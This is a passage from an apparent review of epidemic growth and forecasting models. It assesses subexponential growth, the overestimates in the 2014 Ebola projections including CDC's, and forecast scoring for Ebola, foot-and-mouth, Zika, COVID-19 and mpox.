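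### Is subexponential growth the rule?

Chowell and colleagues concluded that early epidemic growth is usually subexponential. But both comparisons used convenience samples, and more than half of their outbreaks were of a single disease, so neither can show what share of influenza or measles outbreaks grow subexponentially.

Viboud et al. and Chowell et al. started each window at the first count in an unbroken rise, which adds another bias. Suppose expected cases grow by 20% a week, from 20 to 24, 29 and 35. If chance lowers the first count to 15, the window starts there, and weekly growth seems to slow from 60% to 21%. If chance raises the first count to 26, cases fall to 24 the next week, so the window starts a week later. The rule therefore tends to keep first counts that are too low and drop those that are too high, which makes early growth look faster than it was. Fixing C(0) at the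 low first count makes the error worse.

Champredon and Earn objected to the cap on p and the choice of windows, but they still called the observation that growth is typically subexponential important. That seems fair, since the cap alone can't explain the low average and the AIDS results agree with independent national data. The evidence is good enough that forecasters shouldn't assume exponential growth without checking, particularly for diseases that spread through close contact.

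Some later papers describe the findings more broadly than the estimates support. Shanafelt and colleagues cite Viboud and colleagues as evidence of early subexponential growth across many diseases, including influenza, smallpox and plague, but the intervals for all three outbreaks include exponential growth (p = 1). A forecaster relying on this citation might assume the next influenza pandemic will grow subexponentially, although the study's one influenza outbreak grew almost exponentially.

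Better samples are available. Viboud and colleagues recommend analysing many years of measles epidemics in England and Wales, and influenza epidemics in places with reliable local data. For 1918, Mills and colleagues used weekly deaths from 45 cities, none of which was chosen for the shape of its curve. The first weeks of deaths would need careful treatment, but a study of all 45 cities could estimate how often growth slowed early in that pandemic, which is impossible with data from a single city.

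## The 2014 Ebola epidemic and its forecasts

The West African Ebola epidemic began in the Guinean district of Guéckédou around December 2013 and spread for about three months before Guinea notified the World Health Organization. By 31 August 2014, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 3,685 cases. Most forecasters assumed that growth would stay exponential, and most predicted far more cases than occurred. Researchers disagree about how much of the error came from this assumption and how much from the response to the epidemic, which changed its course.

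### The CDC projection

The best-known projection came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in September 2014. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, used a spreadsheet model called EbolaResponse, fitted to cases reported up to late August. They estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. Multiplying by 2.5 to correct for underreporting gave 1.4 million.

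The model divides patients into three groups. Patients at home without isolation each infect 1.8 people on average, or 0.3 a day for six days. Those in hospitals or Ebola treatment units infect 0.12, and those who receive safer care at home or in the community, with a safe burial if they die, infect 0.18. In the scenarios for Liberia, 10% of patients start in treatment units and 8% in safer care, so each case infects about 1.5 people on average. The epidemic then grows almost exponentially until much of the population has been infected.

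Meltzer and colleagues fitted the model to cumulative cases by eye, adjusting the share of patients in each group, the risk of transmission and the number of imported cases until the curve matched the reports. About two weeks later, the model's estimate was 9% too high for Liberia (2,618 cases against 2,407 reported) and 7% too low for Sierra Leone (1,505 against 1,620).

A model that is accurate over two weeks can be badly wrong over the 145 days to 20 January. Liberia's cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days, and the model put the country's total at about 6,000 by 30 September. Doubling every 20 days from then on would give 290,000 cases by 20 January, while doubling every 15 days would give more than a million, before allowing for a shortage of susceptible people. The only range Meltzer and colleagues gave for the January total was the gap between the uncorrected and corrected figures.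 They suggested limiting such projections to about three months, because people might change their behaviour.

Meltzer and colleagues derived their correction factor of 2.5 from the number of hospital beds in use. Their model implied that Ebola patients in Liberia occupied 143 beds on 28 August, while experts put the number at 320. The ratio is 2.2, so 2.5 may be slightly too high. Meltzer and colleagues also applied this Liberian factor to Sierra Leone.

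In a much more hopeful scenario from the same report, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or safer care by late December. By the model's numbers, growth stops when just under half of patients are isolated in one of these ways, because each case then infects one other person on average.

Meltzer and colleagues simulated the effect of delaying a 90-day expansion that raised the share of Liberian patients in treatment units to 70%. Daily new cases peaked at 1,335 when the expansion started on 23 September and at 4,178 when it started a month later. When it started on 22 November, daily new cases had reached 10,184 by 20 January and were still rising.

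### Comparing the projection with the outcome

The epidemic ended with 28,610 reported cases, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017). The projection of 1.4 million is not directly comparable with that total, although it is 49 times as large. The projection includes unreported cases and ends on 20 January, while the final count covers only reported cases but includes Guinea and all the later months.

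A fairer comparison uses reported cases on both sides. The two countries can't have reported more than 28,610 cases by 20 January, so the projection of 550,000 reported cases was at least 19 times too high. It was probably closer to 30 times too high, since all the affected countries together had reported only 19,497 cases by 24 December.

Multiplying both numbers by the factor of 2.5 leaves their ratio unchanged. If reporting improved later in the epidemic, the final count needs a smaller correction, and the 1.4 million figure was even further off.

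### Forecasts that assumed no new response

Other forecasters made the same kind of error. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a 2015 review by Chretien, Riley and George, covers 66 modelling studies. Only 15 gave numerical forecasts of cumulative cases that could be checked against later WHO reports. These studies contained 22 models that assumed no response beyond the measures already in place, and 18 of them predicted too many cases. The paper's peer reviewers noted in their published comments that the forecasts differed by orders of magnitude.

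Chretien and colleagues then examined which features were associated with larger errors. They measured each error as a percentage of the actual count, so a forecast of 300 cases when 100 occurred has an error of 200%.

| Feature of the forecast | Associated change in percentage error |
|---|---|
| Each extra week between forecast and target date | 29% higher |
| Each week later in the epidemic that the forecast was made | 14% lower |
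| A method that restrains growth ("dampening") | 90% lower |

If the weekly effect compounds, forecasting four weeks further ahead nearly triples the error. Dampening would reduce a 500% error to 50%.

The dampening result is strong evidence that forecasters needed to allow for slowing, but it doesn't identify the cause. The dampening category includes both transmission rates that decline over time and uneven contact between places, so it covers both sides of the later dispute. All 22 models also describe the same epidemic. Once its growth slowed, every forecast without dampening was likely to be too high, but the dampened forecasts could have been worse in an epidemic that kept growing.

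The review also supports the warning by King and colleagues about cumulative data, because intervals for R0 were about 85% narrower in models fitted to cumulative counts. The review could not compare models under equal conditions, but a later Ebola forecasting challenge did so using simulated epidemics.

### Exponential countries and slower districts

Most of these forecasters worked from national totals, because WHO did not publish district data until November 2014. Chowell and colleagues (2015) used the district data to compare district growth with national growth. Liberia's cumulative cases grew roughly exponentially from early June to mid-September, and Sierra Leone's from mid-July to late October.

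The researchers also studied the largest outbreak in each district that had reported at least 100 cases. In 22 districts, the curve of cumulative cases bent downwards on a logarithmic axis over at least three generations of infection, or about six weeks. Linear or quadratic growth fitted these curves better than exponential growth.

Part of the bend could come from using cumulative counts. Suppose a district's outbreak starts with five imported cases in one week, and weekly cases then grow by exactly 40% a week. Cumulative cases grow by 140% in the next week, then by 82%, 63% and 54% in the three weeks after that. The cumulative curve bends on a logarithmic scale even though transmission hasn't slowed. This effect fades after the first few weeks, so it is unlikely to explain all 22 districts, but a test on weekly cases would have been more convincing.

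National growth could also speed up. In *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number of the 2014 West Africa Ebola Outbreak*, Towers, Patterson-Lomba and Castillo-Chavez (2014) fitted exponential curves to new case counts over short, overlapping periods. In Guinea and Liberia, the growth rate rose between mid-July and mid-August, around the time Ebola reached the capitals, Conakry and Monrovia. Towers and colleagues also considered changes in surveillance and the harmful effects of mass quarantines as possible causes.

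The doubling time also depends on whether it is calculated from new or cumulative cases. Towers and colleagues estimated that new cases in Guinea grew by about 5.2% a day from July to early September, doubling every 13 days. CDC's *Questions and Answers* on its projection gave a doubling time of 30 to 40 days for Guinea. The CDC figure probably refers to cumulative cases, which rose more slowly in percentage terms because they included the wave from earlier in the year.

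### How local outbreaks add up

Staggered local outbreaks can produce a national curve that grows faster than any of its parts. Suppose each district has au² cumulative cases u weeks after its outbreak starts, and s new districts become infected each week. Adding up the districts gives a total at time t of

s∫₀ᵗ au² du = sat³/3

The total grows as the cube of time, so adding outbreaks at a constant rate raises p in the generalised-growth model from 1/2 to 2/3, but growth remains subexponential.

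Exponential growth requires new districts to become infected faster and faster. This can happen if each case has a small chance, ε, of starting an outbreak in a new district. If the total grows at rate λ, each district's outbreak has to produce enough new outbreaks to sustain that rate:

1 = ε∫₀^∞ 2au e^(−λu) du = 2aε/λ²

so λ = √(2aε). With a = 1 and ε = 0.03, λ is 0.245 per week and the national total doubles every 20 days, although growth in every district is quadratic.

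The next table gives cumulative cases when each district has u² cases after u weeks. In the third column, one new district becomes infected every two weeks. In the last column, the number of newly infected districts doubles every four weeks, starting from one.

| Week | One district | New districts at a constant rate | New districts at a doubling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| 8 | 64 | 120 | 96 |
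| 12 | 144 | 364 | 336 |
| 16 | 256 | 816 | 928 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,540 | 2,256 |
| 24 | 576 | 2,600 | 5,088 |

The two national totals are hard to tell apart for the first 16 weeks, but by week 24 the faster-growing one is nearly twice the other. It depends on 63 districts being infected by then, compared with 12 for the slower one. This kind of exponential growth can't last, because a country soon runs out of uninfected districts.

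Chowell and colleagues (2015) found that a new district became infected every 13 days on average in Guinea (standard deviation 14 days) and Liberia (15.5 days), and every 10 days in Sierra Leone (11 days). If districts became infected at random at a constant rate, the standard deviation of these gaps would equal the mean, so the figures are roughly consistent with a constant rate. But they are averages over the whole period, and the rate could have been higher in the summer.

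Constant seeding alone doesn't explain Liberia's 15 weeks of near-exponential growth. Between weeks 5 and 20, the per-capita growth rate of a cubic curve falls from 0.6 to 0.15 per week, which would be easy to see on a logarithmic plot. The arrival of Ebola in Monrovia may explain the difference, because an outbreak in a large city can add cases much faster than the rural outbreaks before it.

National case counts that form a straight line on a logarithmic plot are therefore weak evidence that growth will continue. Chowell and colleagues (2015) recommended limiting exponential forecasts of Ebola to two to four generations of transmission, or one to two months ahead.

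### Estimates of p and R

Viboud and colleagues fitted the generalised-growth model to the largest district outbreaks and found that p ranged from 0.14 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.59. The next table lists some of their results alongside reproduction numbers that Chowell and colleagues (2016) estimated from about four generations of data.

| District | p (95% interval) | R (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
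| Guéckédou, Guinea | 0.71 (0.31–1.0) | 1.46 (1.24–1.90) |
| Montserrado, Liberia (includes Monrovia) | 0.60 (0.46–0.77) | 1.46 (1.24–1.93) |
| Margibi, Liberia | close to 1 | 1.99 (1.52–2.86) |
| Bombali, Sierra Leone | close to 1 | 1.94 (1.53–2.14) |
| Kenema, Sierra Leone | very low | 1.24 (1.11–1.41) |
| Bomi, Liberia | 0.14 | 1.05 (1.00–1.20) |

Growth clearly differed between districts, but probably by less than the range of p suggests. For most districts, Chowell and colleagues (2016) had only seven or eight weekly counts, and chance can change the estimate of p a lot in such a short series. They also found that districts with a higher p tended to have a higher R (a rank correlation of 0.81), as expected when both come from the same fitted curve.

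The estimate of R for Montserrado depended heavily on the fitting window. Four generations of data gave an R of 1.46, while the estimate at the fifth generation was 2.5 (2.0 to 2.7), the highest of the West African districts in the study. The intervals for the two estimates don't overlap, most likely because reported cases accelerated as Ebola spread through Monrovia. A curve with p capped at 1 can only partly fit that acceleration.

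*Assessing the relationship between epidemic growth scaling and epidemic size* used negative binomial errors, which allow for more scatter, and still found mostly subexponential growth in 24 local outbreaks. Outbreaks with a higher p also tended to be larger. Those with p between 0.3 and 0.4 had roughly 350 to 460 cases, while those with p above 0.6 had 840 to 2,500.

This relationship is less useful for forecasting than it seems. The main estimates of p use data up to the peak, which a forecaster can't identify until it has passed, and the relationship was weaker when the data ended one to three weeks earlier. The fitted relationship also predicted about twice the actual number of cases in two earlier outbreaks: 541 instead of 256 in Congo in 1976, and 824 instead of 418 in Uganda in 2000.

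The best support for subexponential growth comes from the branching-process model of Zarebski, Moss and McCaw, in which each case causes a random number of further cases. The model showed consistent slowing in both case counts and chains of infection, but changes in people's behaviour would also slow both.

### The case for the CDC projection

CDC's modellers have a strong defence, because they had not forecast 1.4 million cases as the most likely outcome. "Our forecasts are based on the idea that nothing will change," Meltzer said in Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models*. The September report stated that the higher projections would become very unlikely once governments carried out the measures they had announced, and CDC called the estimates a warning and a call to action. Since conditions did change, the epidemic's actual course can't prove those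 projections wrong.

The epidemic did end. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion in aid by March 2015. The United States sent about 3,000 military personnel, who helped build treatment units and train staff. People also changed how they buried the dead. *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change* cites a study of people who caught Ebola at funerals. Of those who answered a question about touching the corpse, 65% had done so, and this share fell significantly after October 2014.

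Fairly small reductions in transmission could have had a large effect. Estimates of R0 range from 1.2 to 2.2, so cutting transmission by 17% to 55% would have stopped growth. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, estimated that 20% of Liberian patients were in treatment units between 23 September and 31 October, and another 35% were in community centres or similarly safe settings. In the CDC model, that combination lowers the reproduction number from 1.5 to 0.9.

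Those shares are close to one of the September control scenarios, which assumed that 25% of patients would be in treatment units and 30% in safer care from late September. On this view, the model reasonably projected what would happen if countries responded, as they then did. Washington and Meltzer estimated that the measures prevented about 9,100 cases by the end of October, by which time Liberia had had about 6,200 cases.

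Evidence from Lofa County, an early centre of the epidemic in Liberia, also suggests that behaviour change helped reduce transmission. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* fitted a model to cases from June and July and included the later increase in treatment beds. Without behaviour change, half of the simulations reached at least 13,411 reported cases by 1 November. Actual weekly cases fell from hundreds in August to four in the first week of November. A version of the model fitted to the whole outbreak matched the data poorly until the modellers added growing public awareness.

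The early projections may have been valuable even if they were too high. Chowell and colleagues (2017) criticise the exponential assumption but write that the projections probably helped bring about the international response. Health officials in September 2014 also had to weigh the risk of unused beds against the risk of having too few.

### The case that the curve was wrong

The main problem with the defence is timing. Liberia's exponential phase ended in mid-September, before CDC published its report on 26 September, and cases across the region peaked in early October. Aid that arrived after the first slowing can't have caused it, but earlier work by local health teams and communities could have. The timing is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that the projection saved Liberia than against the claim that conditions changed.

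The estimate of prevented cases is also not fully independent, because Washington and Meltzer used the same EbolaResponse model, fitted to cases up to 15 November. To estimate what would have happened without treatment units and safer care, they moved the isolated patients into the group that infects 1.8 people each. The calculation therefore relies on the disputed assumption that growth would otherwise have been exponential.

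The control scenarios give another reason for doubt. Even in the scenario where the 90-day expansion began on 23 September, the model predicted a peak of 1,335 new cases a day in Liberia. At that rate, Liberia alone would have passed the reported total for the entire epidemic in 22 days. Either isolation increased much faster than in this scenario, or cases would have grown more slowly than the model predicted even without the increase.

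Guéckédou is the most direct test, because growth there seemed to slow before any organised response. But the interval for p is 0.31 to 1.0, so the data don't rule out exponential growth. An outbreak with 100 cases, initially growing at 5% a day, would have about 510 cases after 60 days if p = 0.31, 870 if p = 0.71 and 2,000 if p = 1.

A model that allowed for fewer people at risk did forecast the slowdown. Eisenberg, Eisenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting and Uncertainty in Modeling the 2014-2015 Ebola Epidemic in West Africa*, fitted a model to data up to 1 October, when the international response was expanding. They multiplied the population by a factor, k, that combined the share of people at risk with the share of cases reported. The best fits correctly predicted that growth would slow in Liberia and continue in Sierra Leone, and their forecasts for October were close to the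 reported totals.

However, values of k from 0.001 to 1 fitted the early data about equally well. With k = 0.002 and an R0 of 1.8, Liberia's epidemic would end at about 6,300 reported cases, but with k = 1 it would reach about 3.1 million. The best-fitting curve was a good forecast, but someone using the model on 1 October would have had little reason to trust that curve over the others. A low k could also reflect precautions that people had already taken.

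Both explanations can produce nearly the same case total, so the totals can't distinguish between them. Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported a combined 2,914 cases by 31 August, and that total was doubling about every 20 days. The next table projects it to 20 January under three simple assumptions.

| Assumption | Cumulative cases by 20 January |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth throughout | 400,000 |
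| Generalised growth from 31 August, with p = 0.59 | 43,000 |
| Exponential growth until 30 September, then a constant number of new cases a day | 40,000 |

The first figure is below CDC's projection of 550,000 cases because it applies one doubling time to both countries, whereas CDC modelled Liberia's faster growth separately. Replacing the exponential curve with one that uses the average district value of p removes about nine-tenths of the projected cases, without assuming any new response. Lowering the reproduction number from about 1.5 to 1 at the end of September reduces the projection by almost exactly the same amount. Both reduced projections are still above the final count for all three countries.

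A wrong growth curve can't fully explain the forecast errors, because new cases never decline under the generalised-growth model, and in Liberia they fell sharply. Something else must have pushed the reproduction number below 1, such as safer burials, isolation or a shortage of susceptible contacts in the affected communities. The aid response can't fully explain the errors either, because growth had slowed in many districts and in Liberia as a whole before most of the aid arrived. A combination of the two explanations fits the evidence best, and changes in local behaviour probably contributed to both the early slowing and the later decline.

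## Forecasts scored on cases the models had not seen

Researchers can't tell how much of the error in the 2014 forecasts came from the growth assumption, because they can't rerun the West African epidemic without the response. A better test is to have several models predict the same later cases and then score them. Researchers can do this in real time, fitting the models before those cases happen, or retrospectively, by hiding the end of a finished series. Retrospective tests are easier to run but tend to make the models look more accurate than they would in real time, because researchers have usually seen the whole curve before choosing what to fit, and the early counts already include corrections and late reports.

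### Four simulated Ebola outbreaks

In late 2015, a US National Institutes of Health programme called RAPIDD ran a forecasting competition on simulated Ebola outbreaks, which Viboud, Sun and colleagues describe in *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge*. The organisers generated four outbreaks with a model of individual households in Liberia, added reporting errors, and released the data in five instalments, from early growth to decline. After each instalment, eight teams forecast weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. They couldn't see the later cases, so the test was as strict as a real-time one.

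Control measures ended the first three outbreaks, and the data became poorer from the first to the third. Measures in the fourth were too weak to stop transmission during the 39 weeks of the challenge. The next table gives the average percentage error of the 20 weekly forecasts for each outbreak.

| Forecast | Outbreak 1 | Outbreak 2 | Outbreak 3 | Outbreak 4 (uncontrolled) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
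| Best single model | 10% | 27% | 36% | 15% | 30% |
| Median single model | 24% | 48% | 63% | 24% | 40% |
| Worst single model | 64% | 84% | 156% | 60% | 83% |
| Plain average of the models | 13% | 39% | 51% | 16% | 30% |
| Bayesian average | 9% | 40% | 46% | 13% | 27% |
| Autoregressive baseline | 31% | 37% | 124% | 35% | 57% |

Across all four outbreaks, the plain average of the models did as well as the best single model. The Bayesian average, which gives more weight to models that were accurate at earlier dates, did slightly better, although the organisers introduced it only after the challenge. In outbreaks 2 and 3, the best single model had a clearly lower percentage error than the Bayesian average, although Viboud and colleagues write that the Bayesian average always outperformed the individual models. Nobody could have known in advance which model would be best in those outbreaks.

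The forecasts could not have been much more accurate. Even when the organisers refitted the model that had generated the outbreaks to the distorted reports of them, its weekly forecasts were wrong by 24% on average.

The autoregressive baseline predicts each week's cases from those of the previous three weeks, without any theory of how epidemics grow. It beat both averages in outbreak 2 and did badly in outbreak 3. The challenge included no plain exponential or no-change forecast, so its results don't show how either would have ranked.

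The low percentage errors for outbreak 4 are misleading. An error of 20 cases is 2% of a weekly count of 1,000 but 100% of a count of 20. Outbreak 4 was uncontrolled and its counts stayed large, while the three controlled outbreaks ended with small counts, which inflated their percentage errors. The median error in predicting the date of the peak was eight weeks for outbreak 4 and zero for the other three.

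### Why the logistic model came last

A team from Arizona State University entered the logistic model, which had the lowest average accuracy of all the entries. No team entered the generalised-growth model or any of its extensions. *Using phenomenological models for forecasting the 2015 Ebola challenge* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2018) reports that the logistic forecasts consistently put the final size too low (average error 49%), the peak too low (40%) and the peak date too early (36%).

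These errors are consistent with the weakness described earlier, that a logistic curve predicts an outbreak will end soon whenever growth slows. The simulated outbreaks began with a reproduction number of 1.5 to 1.6, which then fell as people changed their behaviour and treatment units opened.

After the challenge, the team retrospectively compared the logistic model with the generalised Richards model on the same outbreaks. The average error in weekly cases was 78.0 with the logistic model and 60.8 with the generalised Richards model, a 22% reduction. The generalised Richards estimates of final size also improved as more data arrived, while the logistic estimates stayed too low. However, the generalised Richards model adds two parameters to the logistic equation, p for slower early growth and a for the shape of the peak, so the gain can't all be credited to subexponential growth.

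One of the two most accurate entries, from Imperial College London, had only two parameters, as the logistic model did, so having few parameters was not the problem. The other was an SEIR model. Both let the reproduction number drift over time, and both teams fitted them only to the recent part of each outbreak, whereas the Arizona team fitted the logistic curve from the first week. Forecasters who refit a model to recent data need to assume only that transmission will change gradually over the next four weeks, not that one equation describes the whole epidemic.

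More detailed mechanisms didn't guarantee better forecasts either. An SEIR model with three levels of transmission risk came third, an agent-based model ranked in the middle, and another SEIR model came second to last.

That second-to-last model expressed its uncertainty better than the logistic model did. The organisers asked every team for a range that should contain the true count half the time. One team gave none, and the other teams' ranges contained the true count only 39% of the time on average. The logistic model's ranges were among the narrowest, at about 10% of the forecast, even though its forecasts were the least accurate. The second-to-last model's ranges were about 160% of its forecasts and were among the best calibrated. A health official who saw those ranges would have known not to rely on the central number.

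Across all teams, forecast intervals for the final size were too high 33% of the time, too low 18% of the time, and contained the true value in the remaining half. Weekly forecasts were also more often too high than too low. But in the uncontrolled outbreak, every model underestimated the final size, and most predicted that cases would peak during the challenge, which did not happen. Shortly before the fourth forecast date, reporting noise made cases seem to fall. The models projected a lasting decline, as did the model that had generated the data when it was refitted. Even a model that allows for continued growth will forecast too few cases if it treats a random dip as a change in transmission.

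### Foot-and-mouth disease in 2001

The comparison that most clearly favours generalised growth over an exponential curve uses daily counts of infected premises in the UK's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, which peaked on day 43. Shanafelt and colleagues fitted the generalised-growth model to the first 10 days of data, then the first 15, and so on up to 45, and each time forecast the next ten days.

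With 10 to 15 days of data, the confidence interval for p ran from about 0.5 to 1, so the data couldn't rule out exponential growth. From day 20 onwards, p was around 0.6 and the interval lay well below 1. The generalised-growth forecasts then followed the rising phase closely, while the exponential forecasts became steadily worse. Shanafelt and colleagues show the errors only in graphs and don't include a no-change forecast.

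Part of the exponential model's failure may come from how it was fitted, with C(0) fixed at 1, the first observation. If infected farms follow the generalised-growth equation with p = 0.6, r = 0.6 and one initial farm, there are about 190 infected farms by day 30 and 170 more in the next ten days. An exponential curve fitted to the first 30 days predicts about 470 more if it has to start from one farm, and about 215 more if the starting level is also estimated. Both forecasts are too high, but the fixed start accounts for most of the error in the first.

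The test was also less realistic than it seems. The series begins on 6 February, but inspectors did not discover the disease until 20 February, at an Essex slaughterhouse. At least 57 farms were already infected when they confirmed the first case. Nobody could have made the day-10 forecast at the time, because the outbreak was still undiscovered. The early dates in the series must have come from later investigation.

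Bans on moving livestock began between 21 and 23 February, just over two weeks into the series. The windows that gave a clear p of 0.6 include days when the bans may already have been slowing the spread, so the fit can't show whether growth would have slowed without them. This doesn't affect the scoring of the forecasts.

Forecasts made with the generalised Richards model between days 40 and 65 were reliable near and just after the epidemic's peak. They could not reproduce its long tail, a 140-day period in which an average of three farms a day reported infections.

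### Zika in Antioquia in 2016

*Using Phenomenological Models to Characterize Transmissibility and Forecast Patterns and Final Burden* compared the generalised Richards model with the logistic model on the 2016 Zika epidemic in Antioquia, Colombia. It fitted both models to the first 20 to 70 days of suspected cases and projected the rest of the epidemic. The forecasts were also retrospective, because the series listed cases by the date symptoms began, which health services learn only later.

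On day 30, six days before the peak, the generalised Richards forecast was within 22% of the actual epidemic size. The logistic model consistently underestimated the size, as it had in the Ebola challenge. The next table gives the sum of squared errors for the earliest forecast and for one made after the peak.

| Data used | Generalised Richards | Logistic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 days | 35,387 | 45,271 | 22% |
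| First 50 days | 5,256 | 12,248 | 57% |

The more flexible model's advantage was much smaller before the peak, when a forecast would have been most useful. The outbreak was also unusually short, so most of its growth had already happened by day 30. Seasonal factors or control measures may have ended it early. One such outbreak is weak evidence that the model can predict final size a month in advance. The comparison also included neither an exponential nor a no-change forecast.

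### Sub-epidemic models

All the curves so far have a single rise. A sub-epidemic model adds up several overlapping curves, which might represent outbreaks in different towns or social groups. In the version that Chowell, Tariq and Hyman introduced in 2019, each sub-epidemic follows the generalised logistic equation:

C_i' = rA_i(t)C_i^p(1 − C_i/K_i)

The switch A_i(t) is 0 until the previous sub-epidemic passes a threshold number of cases, and 1 from then on. The sizes can decline from one sub-epidemic to the next, for example as

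K_i = K_1e^(−q(i−1))

Suppose the first sub-epidemic has 1,000 cases, q is 0.5 and the threshold is 200. The next four have about 607, 368, 223 and 135 cases. The last never reaches the threshold, so the epidemic ends at about 2,330 cases. If q were 0, every sub-epidemic would have 1,000 cases and the epidemic would never end. A forecaster who has seen only the first sub-epidemic has no direct information about q, so the model can represent a second wave but cannot predict its size.

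This flexibility made a large difference to early COVID-19 forecasts. On 13 February 2020, when Zhejiang had 1,145 cumulative cases, Roosa, Lee and colleagues fitted the generalised logistic, Richards and sub-epidemic models to 23 days of reports. They used the models to make real-time forecasts 5 and 10 days ahead (*Short-term Forecasts of the COVID-19 Epidemic in Guangdong and Zhejiang, China*, 2020).

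| Model | Zhejiang forecast for 18 February | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised logistic | 1,181 | 1,276 |
| Richards | 1,186 | 1,279 |
| Sub-epidemic | 1,405 | 1,853 |

The sub-epidemic forecast is higher than the upper limits of the other two models, although all three used the same data. Each interval allows for uncertainty about its model's parameters but not about whether the outbreak will have another wave. In Guangdong, the three forecasts for the same date ranged only from 1,290 to 1,304 cases.

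Roosa and colleagues published the forecasts on 22 February, a day before the ten-day period ended, so the paper contains no scores. They warned that a change in case definition around 6 February might explain part of the slowdown in Zhejiang. They trusted the sub-epidemic model more because its wider intervals allowed for that possibility. They made the forecasts when new cases in both provinces were already slowing, so the forecasts do not show how the models would perform in a new surge.

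*Multi-model forecasts of the ongoing Ebola epidemic* scored four-week forecasts of the 2019 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo from two sub-epidemic models, a double logistic curve, and a method that changed models as the outbreak progressed. A model's performance in one phase of the outbreak did not clearly predict its performance in the next. Forecasters therefore can't safely choose the growth curve that did best last month, and weighting an average of models by past accuracy may help less than expected.

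### Exponential and no-change forecasts of hospital patients

A flexible model is useful only if it beats simple alternatives. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) tested 14 models, including an exponential curve and a forecast that the number of hospital patients will stay at its average for the past seven days. They used 324 simulated outbreaks of respiratory disease, then tested the models retrospectively on the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital in Sweden, France, Belgium, the Czech Republic and the United States in 2020. None of the 14 was a generalised-growth model.

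The next table gives each model's average percentage error with its worst 5% of forecasts removed. The hospital SIR model was the best single model on the real data at 14 days.

| Forecast | Simulated, 7 days | Simulated, 14 days | COVID-19, 7 days | COVID-19, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 55% | 100% | 26% | 38% |
| Exponential | 17% | 39% | 22% | 49% |
| Hospital SIR model | 37% | 57% | 18% | 31% |
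| Median of all 14 models | | | 14% | 27% |

The exponential curve had the lowest error of all 14 models on the simulated outbreaks at both horizons. On the COVID-19 data, it was slightly more accurate than the no-change forecast at 7 days but less accurate at 14. Brouwer and colleagues also regard exponential projections beyond two weeks as unreliable.

Béchade and colleagues refitted the exponential curve at each forecast date, and its rate could be negative, so it could follow a decline as well as growth. They describe fitting every model to the whole series up to that date, but this is hard to reconcile with the low errors, because a single exponential can't follow both a rise and a fall. The fits probably used a shorter window of recent data.

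The no-change forecast did badly on the simulated outbreaks mainly because of their declines. If patient numbers double in two weeks, a no-change forecast is 50% too low, but if they fall by three-quarters, it is 300% too high. Since no forecast can be more than 100% too low, an average error of 100% must come largely from forecasts that were too high while numbers were falling. A ranking by percentage error therefore provides little evidence about which model is best during growth.

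The exponential model ranked much worse when the score included its intervals, which were sometimes far too wide. Its equation is one likely cause:

h(t) = ae^(b(t−c))

A change in c has the same effect as a change in a, so no data can determine both. The fitting software may then report very large uncertainty even when the curve fits well.

Béchade and colleagues also grouped the 14-day forecasts by the reproduction number on the forecast date. The ranking of models depended on whether the outbreak was growing or shrinking. When the reproduction number was above 1.2, the best model predicted hospital patients, new infections and mobility together. New infections rise before hospital numbers do, so they give an early warning that a curve fitted only to hospital numbers cannot. When the reproduction number was below 0.5, the best model was an SEIR model that used mobility data, although seven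 other models had beaten it during high transmission.

### Combining models with different growth assumptions

Of the 19 models and combinations compared with the no-change forecast in the COVID-19 test, only the hospital SIR model and the median of all 14 models beat it at 14 days. The plain average of the same 14 models had an error of 145%, compared with 27% for the median.

One extreme forecast can distort an average. If five models predict 90, 100, 110, 120 and 900 patients, the average is 264 but the median is 110. Exponential growth makes such extreme forecasts more likely, because a small error in the rate becomes a large error in the count. The plain average worked well in the RAPIDD challenge because none of the eight models had such large errors on average.

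The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected real-time forecasts from many research groups, produced similar results. According to Béchade and colleagues, an evaluation of 27 models of COVID-19 deaths found that about two-thirds beat a simple baseline, no single model was consistently best, and the combined forecast was the most accurate on average. The hub first combined the submissions by averaging them and later switched to the median.

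Béchade and colleagues tried to improve on the median by choosing models according to the current reproduction number. On simulated outbreaks, this worked better than the other ways of combining models. On the COVID-19 data, the simpler median was usually better, and the new method beat it in 27% of the 7-day forecasts and 40% of the 14-day ones.

In the simulated outbreaks, the spread of the 14 models' forecasts had a correlation of 0.51 with the error of their median a week later. The median was nearly always accurate when the models agreed closely, but it could be accurate or far off when they disagreed. If an exponential curve and a slowing curve give very different numbers for next month, the gap is a warning that the data can't support a precise forecast.

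### Mpox in five cities

*Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* (Green, Overton and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison of slowing and non-slowing growth. It retrospectively forecasts the 2022 mpox outbreaks in Barcelona, London, Madrid, New York and San Francisco. Most cases were among men who have sex with men, a population in which a few people have very many partners. Those people tend to catch the disease early, so transmission can slow long before most of the population has been infected.

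Green and colleagues compared five models:

- A random walk in case numbers, whose central forecast is that cases stay at their current level.
- A renewal model whose reproduction number, R, stays at its latest value in the central forecast. Growth continues exponentially until susceptible people run short.
- The same renewal model with a steady downward drift in R.
- A renewal model in which R falls as the share of people infected rises.
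- A renewal model in which R falls over time along an S-shaped curve.

In the last model, R declines from R0 to a lower level, R_floor:

R(t) = R_floor + (R0 − R_floor)/(1 + e^(−δ(T−t)))

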